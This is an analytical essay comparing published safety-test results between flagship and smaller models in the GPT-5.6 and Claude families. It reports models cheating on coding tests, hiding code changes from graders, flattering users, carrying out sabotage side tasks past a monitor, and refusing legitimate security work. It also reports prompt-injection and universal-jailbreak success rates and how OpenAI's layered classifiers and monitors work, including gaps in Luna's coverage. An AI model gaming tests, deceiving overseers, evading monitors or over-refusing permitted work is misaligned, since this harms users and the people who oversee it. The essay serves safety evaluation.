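DeepSeek has said which model it distilled its small models from, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed distillation within the GPT-5.6 or Claude families, so size or later training, rather than distillation, could explain any difference between models in those families. The two companies' published scores still show how large an error a developer would have made by assuming that a smaller model would score the same as its flagship.

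### Sol, Terra and Luna

In July 2026, OpenAI gave all three GPT-5.6 models the same behaviour tests. A score of 1 would be perfect on each.

| Behaviour | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding overwrites of a user's data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding overwrites and also doing the job correctly | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Keeping to the policy on gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Keeping to the policy on self-harm in simulated conversations | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
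| Resisting instructions hidden in search results and function calls | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |

Sol did best at avoiding overwrites. A model that does very little work will rarely overwrite anything, but Sol also led in the second row, so doing less work doesn't explain its result.

Luna's lower score may be due to its size, since OpenAI says its larger models generally do better on complex tasks of this kind. It may also be due to training. With earlier models, OpenAI relied on extra cautious instructions in the prompt, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwrites without them. That training may have worked less well on Luna, whether or not Luna is a distilled model.

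OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, so the size of the random error is unknown. Luna's 10-point deficit would need about 130 tasks per model to be statistically significant, meaning that two equally careful models would differ by that much less than one time in 20. Sol's 2-point lead over Terra would need about 2,800 tasks, so those two models are best treated as tied.

The gore policy bans graphic or gratuitously gory content but doesn't cover violent role-play or help with violence. OpenAI tested the models on difficult conversations based on real ones, without its products' filters. Every gore score in its table, including those of four older models, is a multiple of 1/65, so the test probably has 65 conversations. On that assumption, Sol passed 46, Terra 39 and Luna 38. Two equally good models would differ by eight or more roughly one time in six, so Sol's lead could be due to chance.

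The fall from the previous generation is harder to attribute to chance, since GPT-5.5 passed 52. When OpenAI tested the new August versions of Sol and Luna, both were significantly worse on gore than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in ChatGPT. The whole family seems to have become worse on gore, though the order within it is uncertain. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the newsletter writer thezvi doesn't object to gore that a user wants, but sees the result as a warning sign, because if OpenAI can't control gore, something else may be going wrong.

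The flagship, Sol, did worst of the three models on self-harm. In this test, a second model plays a user in distress over many turns, adapting to each reply, and the score is the share of the tested model's messages that follow OpenAI's policy. Sol broke the policy in 14.4% of its messages and Terra in 5.3%, so using Sol's result to estimate Terra's would have overstated Terra's violation rate almost threefold. The models ranked in the same order on a simpler test that scores only the final reply, but they were less than two points apart. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Terra did best, though it may have had more or better training on these conversations.

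These figures are a poor guide to how often either model fails real users, because OpenAI built the tests from cases its models already handled badly. thezvi also doubts the metric, arguing that a model that never breaks policy may be protecting itself at the expense of someone who needs help. OpenAI's August results raise a similar doubt, because the new Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on simulated self-harm conversations, yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on live traffic.

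Sol also came last in six of the eight categories of forbidden content in July, by less than two points each time, and came first only on gore. If three equally good models took eight unrelated tests, there would be about a 6% chance that one of them came last on at least six. The results are therefore weak evidence that the flagship is slightly more permissive than the other two models.

### Factual errors

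Making things up is the behaviour most clearly linked to size. A small model has less room to store facts, whether or not its developer distilled it. OpenAI found in July that its larger models tended to be more accurate in conversations where users had flagged mistakes by earlier models.

The August results allow a rougher but more informative comparison. OpenAI measured factual errors on three sets of prompts and compared both new models with GPT-5.5 Instant. Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower on all three sets. Luna's was roughly 30% lower on everyday factual questions and on conversations with flagged mistakes, but over 60% lower on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, about the same reduction as Sol's. For every 100 errors the old model made on the first two sets, Sol would make about 40 and Luna about 70, which is 75% more than Sol.

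The same pattern appeared in an older OpenAI family. In its April 2025 system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions about public figures and the smaller o4-mini to 48%. OpenAI attributed the gap to the smaller model knowing less about the world. It did not say that o4-mini was distilled from o3. The older o1 gave false answers to 16%, so training also had a large effect.

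### Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

In Anthropic's October 2025 tests, Haiku 4.5 responded harmlessly 99.38% of the time when users asked for something clearly harmful, and the larger Sonnet 4.5 did so 99.29% of the time. The gap is less than half the margin of error Anthropic published for either figure. Haiku was slightly ahead when the models answered at once, but Sonnet was when they used "extended thinking", a setting in which the model reasons at length first.

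Haiku did significantly better than Claude Opus 4.1, an older and larger model that scored 98.76%. Haiku's rare failures were mostly on scientific subjects such as biological and radiological weapons, where it sometimes treated requests as academic and gave general information, though not in enough detail to be useful for harm.

The two models differed more in how they handled political arguments. Anthropic asks each model to argue each side of an issue, then checks whether the two answers differ substantially in length, tone, hedging or willingness. Without extended thinking, both models gave lopsided pairs of answers 5.3% of the time. Across the modes with and without extended thinking, the rate was 10% for Haiku and 3.3% for Sonnet. If the two modes count equally, the rate with extended thinking must have been about 14.7% for Haiku and about 1.3% for Sonnet.

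That gap is very unlikely to be chance. The percentages fit a test with 75 pairs in each mode, or some multiple of 75. Even with only 75, Haiku would have given 11 lopsided pairs and Sonnet one, and two equally balanced models would differ that much less than 1% of the time. The two models scored the same in standard mode, so a comparison in that mode alone would have missed the gap. Anthropic notes that most of its earlier models did not become more lopsided when they reasoned for longer.

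The averages for cheating on coding tasks were also about equal, but misleading. One test uses hard problems that can lead a model to write code that passes the visible checks without solving the problem, for example by listing the expected answers. Another uses impossible tasks and records whether the model reports that the task is impossible or cheats.

| Cheating rate | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
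|---|---|---|
| Hard coding problems | 6% | 1% |
| Impossible tasks | 30% | 53% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 23% | 20% |

Haiku was more likely to cheat on problems it could in principle have solved, and Sonnet on problems it couldn't. The instruction cut Sonnet's rate by more than half but Haiku's by less than a quarter. Anthropic gives no margins of error for these figures, so the smaller gaps may be noise. Even so, a user who relied on Sonnet's result would have overestimated how much the instruction helps with Haiku.

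Haiku also did worse on a standard test of social bias when the text clearly stated the answer. It got 71.2% of these questions right, compared with 82.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 90.7% for Opus 4.1. Some of the gap is probably due to poor reading rather than prejudice, since the measured bias in Haiku's answers to these questions was close to zero.

Haiku's slight lead over Sonnet in Anthropic's automated audit could easily come from evaluation awareness. Haiku showed signs of suspecting a test in 9% of transcripts. Suppose its lead was 0.3 percentage points. If suspicion kept Haiku from misbehaving in one in 30 of those transcripts and had no effect on Sonnet, that would account for the entire lead. The audit is good evidence that the two models are broadly similar in the situations it covers, but it gives little reason to think Haiku is safer.

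Anthropic discloses that early in training, both Sonnet and Haiku learned partly from reasoning text written by unnamed older models. This is distillation in a broad sense and may be one reason the two behave alike, but their similarity doesn't show that Sonnet taught Haiku.

### Why plain refusals stay close

Refusal of clearly harmful requests varies less within a family than any other behaviour both companies measure. On OpenAI's July test of severe biological requests, Sol scored 0.943, Terra 0.950 and Luna 0.946. On cybersecurity requests from real use, all three scored between 0.981 and 0.987. They were also within two points of one another on asking the user before making a payment or sending an important message, and within about one point on forbidden requests that included images.

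The ranking of models that score this close together means very little. In July, Luna was 1.5 points ahead of Sol on biology requests that could serve good or bad ends, but in August the new Sol was 1.7 points ahead of the new Luna.

Testing and correction during training could explain this closeness without any role for distillation. Anthropic ran its refusal tests on Haiku 4.5 continually during training so that it could intervene if the results were poor. If a developer does this for every model and corrects each one until it meets the same standard, the models will have similar scores.

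Testing may be why siblings' refusals always come out the same, so it would be a mistake to stop testing them because they match. DeepSeek's distilled students, whose refusals are uneven, may show what can happen when nobody tests and corrects each model, though DeepSeek hasn't described its safety testing of them in enough detail to be sure. Behaviour that developers don't check during training, such as political balance in one mode, can differ more between siblings.

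### The Claude 5.5 models

Anthropic's autumn 2026 family has three sizes, and the company has published results for all three on several tests. The smaller models may have been distilled from a larger one, but this is unconfirmed.

Anthropic gave each model 61 harmful coding requests, such as writing malware, and ran each request 10 times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3%, Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2% and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%. Anthropic also asked the models to carry out 112 harmful tasks on a computer, such as collecting people's data without permission. Haiku refused 82.6% of these, and Sonnet and Opus each refused 79.5%. The largest gap in the coding test, between Sonnet and Opus, is equivalent to fewer than three requests, and the gap in the computer test is equivalent to between three and four tasks. Repeating a request 10 times gives a more precise refusal rate for that request but doesn't add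 new requests, so neither result shows that size affects these refusals.

In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that, of the models it evaluated, Opus refused malicious requests least often and helped with legitimate security work most often. Claude Mythos 5.1, from Anthropic's class above Opus, refused the most on both tests. A willingness to help with borderline work could explain both of Opus's results, and a developer can adjust that willingness in a model of any size.

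Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, had the highest scores of any recent model Anthropic tested for behaviour around elections. In this test, a simulated user spends several messages trying to get the model to break Anthropic's rules, for example by producing false information about how to vote. Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 behaved properly throughout 99% of the conversations without a system prompt and 98% with the usual one.

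Prompt injection showed a much wider gap. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. But Haiku's weakness was concentrated in one kind of work:

- In coding tasks, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time.
- In tasks using other tools, they succeeded 4.0% of the time.
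- In tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, they succeeded 24.4% of the time.

In a second test, which used an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models, fewer than one in 1,000 attempts worked on Haiku, in line with Anthropic's strongest models. Opus's results would therefore be a reasonable guide to how Haiku behaves as a coding assistant, but a bad guide to how it behaves when operating a desktop. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for tasks including browser use, where it may have some of the same weakness. These tests left out the extra protections in Anthropic's products, so the risk to customers should be lower.

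### Evaluation awareness and size

Larger Anthropic models don't always recognise tests more often than smaller ones, so a developer can't assume that the flagship's rate is an upper limit for its siblings. In October 2025, the small Haiku 4.5 showed more evaluation awareness than the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5, and far more than the larger but older Opus 4.1. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, another mid-sized model, was significantly more likely than previous models to voice suspicion that it was being tested.

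The design of the test also affects the comparison. Anthropic first ran its audit without a filter for unrealistic scenarios, and Haiku's rate was more than seven times that of Opus 4.1. After Anthropic added the filter and made some related changes, the ratio fell to a little over three. Part of the original gap therefore came from how the models respond to implausible scenarios.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But in its own tests, OpenAI found that Sol reasoned slightly more than GPT-5.5 about how it would be graded or monitored. Neither set of results includes Terra or Luna.

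All these rates count only suspicion that a model writes down, so a low rate can mean either that the model suspects nothing or that it doesn't write its suspicion down. The suspicion can also be mistaken. In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, Sol was entirely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of the samples examined. It is already hard to correct one model's test score for awareness, and using the flagship's rate to correct a sibling's score would add another guess.

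Training methods and test design seem to matter at least as much as size here. A developer has to measure a small model's own awareness of being tested to know whether it behaves well only because it suspects a test.

### Flattery, deception and size

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models, which provided one of the few outside comparisons of large and small models from the same family. Anthropic found that every model tested from either company except o3 showed some sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. The sycophantic models included o4-mini, o3's smaller sibling. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 both often declined to answer questions designed to provoke false answers, in as many as 70% of cases. Neither company had said whether its smaller model was distilled.

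Soon afterwards, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), thezvi asked the companies to include each other's models in every system card, and repeated the request when GPT-5.6 appeared. Shared tests would make it much easier to see whether small models from different developers have the same faults.

Anthropic's 2026 honesty tests found no consistent ranking by size. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and used another model to check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying, flattery and claiming to have finished work that wasn't done. It reports that Opus 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5.5 on most of the eight. But on MASK, a public test that pressures a model to say something it believes is false, Sonnet 5.5 held to its beliefs more often than Opus 5.5, and the older Sonnet 5 did so more often than either.

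Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 scored nearly the same on two other tests. The first measured how often the model used an answer available on the computer and didn't tell the user. Sonnet did this slightly less often than Opus. In the second, Anthropic showed each model a record of a session in which Claude had hidden code changes from an automated grader, and asked it to summarise the work. Sonnet mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time, about as often as Opus.

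The ability to deceive, however, does appear to grow with size. Anthropic asked models to carry out a harmful side task during an ordinary job while an automated monitor watched. When the monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test and Opus 5.5 49% of the time. Sonnet 5.5 also succeeded less often than Opus. Haiku's rate was low partly because the monitor caught most of its attempts, which reflects limited skill, and partly because Haiku often declined to try, which reflects its training. A developer could not assume that another small model would decline as often.

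Larger models may favour their own family's writing less than smaller ones do. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias, Sonnet 4.6 a smaller one, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview almost none, at less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. But Haiku 4.5 was also the oldest of the four, so age could explain the order just as well as size.

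Small models can reasonably be expected to do worse on alignment tests in general. In *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses* (2026), thezvi points out that these tests measure whether a model does what people want, so it makes sense for a less capable model to score lower. A model that misunderstands an instruction can break it without any bad intent. Sonnet 5 fits this argument, since Anthropic found that it fell short of the company's more capable recent models.

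The next release fits this pattern less well. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was its most aligned model yet on the automated audit, ahead of both Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, which is in the class above Opus. Haiku 4.5's close match with Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit well either. Capability probably helps a model behave well, but differences in training are large enough to reverse the order.

### The same safeguard on different models

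A developer can put the same external filter around any model, but how much the filter helps depends on which attacks the model would have fallen for without it. To test this, Anthropic hid malicious instructions in files and websites that Claude would come across while operating a computer, and ran the test with and without its safety classifiers.

| Attacks prevented in computer use | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
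|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 72.2% | 92.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 78.0% | 82.6% |

Haiku was six points behind Sonnet without the classifiers and almost ten points ahead with them. Anthropic gives no margins of error, but that is a large swing, and anyone judging Haiku's protection by Sonnet's result with classifiers would have badly underestimated it. The classifiers stopped 73% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Haiku, but only 21% of those against Sonnet. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Haiku may have been vulnerable to cruder attacks that a classifier can easily spot, or Anthropic may have improved the classifiers between the two releases.

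The models differed little on other kinds of prompt injection. When the hidden instructions were in simulated email, chat and document services, Haiku resisted 92.5% of attacks and Sonnet 92.0%. When they were in files and command outputs, Haiku resisted 93.4% and Sonnet 96.0%. Anthropic didn't use classifiers in these tests, because outside testing had suggested they would add little for Haiku.

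Safety instructions in a prompt also affect models differently. Anthropic tested both models in Claude Code, its coding agent, with 49 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones, some of which could be misused. It then added two existing standard safety instructions, and later a revised set that it wrote after seeing Haiku's results.

| Instructions | Haiku: malicious requests refused | Haiku: legitimate requests helped | Sonnet: malicious requests refused | Sonnet: legitimate requests helped |
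|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.39% | 88.85% | 66.94% | 97.54% |
| Standard | 96.33% | 81.48% | 96.73% | 92.79% |
| Revised | 99.17% | 87.71% | 95.51% | 100.00% |

With the standard instructions, the two models refused malicious requests about equally often, so a test of misuse alone would have suggested that the safeguard worked as well on Haiku as on Sonnet. But Haiku failed to help with 18.5% of the legitimate requests, compared with 7.2% for Sonnet, so the safeguard would have hindered honest security work more often on Haiku.

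The revised instructions fixed much of this. They also raised Haiku's refusals of malicious requests and slightly lowered Sonnet's, which Anthropic considered tolerable. With the same wording, Haiku still refused about 12% of the legitimate requests, while Sonnet refused none. That difference of seven or eight requests out of 61 is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic found the problem only because it had tested Haiku with the instructions in place and included harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

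### What protects Luna

OpenAI gives Luna fewer layers of protection than Sol or Terra, because Luna runs without the classifiers that monitor the other two models' internal activity. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer, runs a separate check on the content, and then resumes or stops the answer.

Luna does have the rest of the system, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity:

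1. OpenAI trained it to refuse forbidden requests.
2. A fast classifier reads every conversation and flags those on a sensitive subject. It is an updated version of the one that OpenAI used with GPT-5.5.
3. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, examines the flagged conversations and blocks high-risk answers.
4. Automated systems watch accounts for suspicious patterns over time, and OpenAI can restrict or ban an account.

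Luna's missing layer matters most at the second step. On Sol and Terra, the safety reasoner checks a conversation if either classifier flags it. Suppose the ordinary classifier catches 90% of dangerous conversations and the one that reads internal activity catches 80%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss 2% of dangerous conversations, while Luna's single classifier would miss 10%. In practice, both would probably tend to miss the same conversations, so the real advantage would be smaller.

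OpenAI's published figures don't show how large the difference between its models is. On a set of difficult examples, OpenAI found that its monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases, but it didn't report separate figures for each model.

The attack tests have a similar gap. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many requests without changes. With blocking off, the best one let an attacker solve 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost exactly Sol's normal score. With OpenAI's first set of safeguards on, the attacker solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI improved them, the attacker solved none. OpenAI compares these results only with Sol's normal score and reports no equivalent for Luna, which has a different first line of detection.

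The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI says it has dealt with those the institute reported, though the institute expects to find more. OpenAI doesn't say which of the three models the institute attacked.

There is a good case for giving Luna lighter protection. It is less skilled than Sol at hacking, so jailbreaking it would help an attacker less, and extra filters add cost and delay to a model meant to be cheap and fast. OpenAI also judged each model's safeguards sufficient for that model's abilities. But it rated Luna High in both biology and cybersecurity, so a jailbreak of Luna would still be serious.

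This concern is practical because users, including attackers, can retry Sol's blocked prompts on a less capable model. According to OpenAI, Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models, so many prompts could be retried this way. The retried prompts will include a higher share of dangerous requests than ordinary traffic does, because Sol's safeguards have already flagged them as suspicious.

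The second model's average refusal rate is therefore the wrong number to rely on, and Sol's is even less relevant. OpenAI could take prompts that Sol's safeguards have blocked, send them to each model it offers for a retry, with that model's own safeguards running, and count how many dangerous prompts get useful answers. The same test would show how many harmless prompts get useful answers on a retry.
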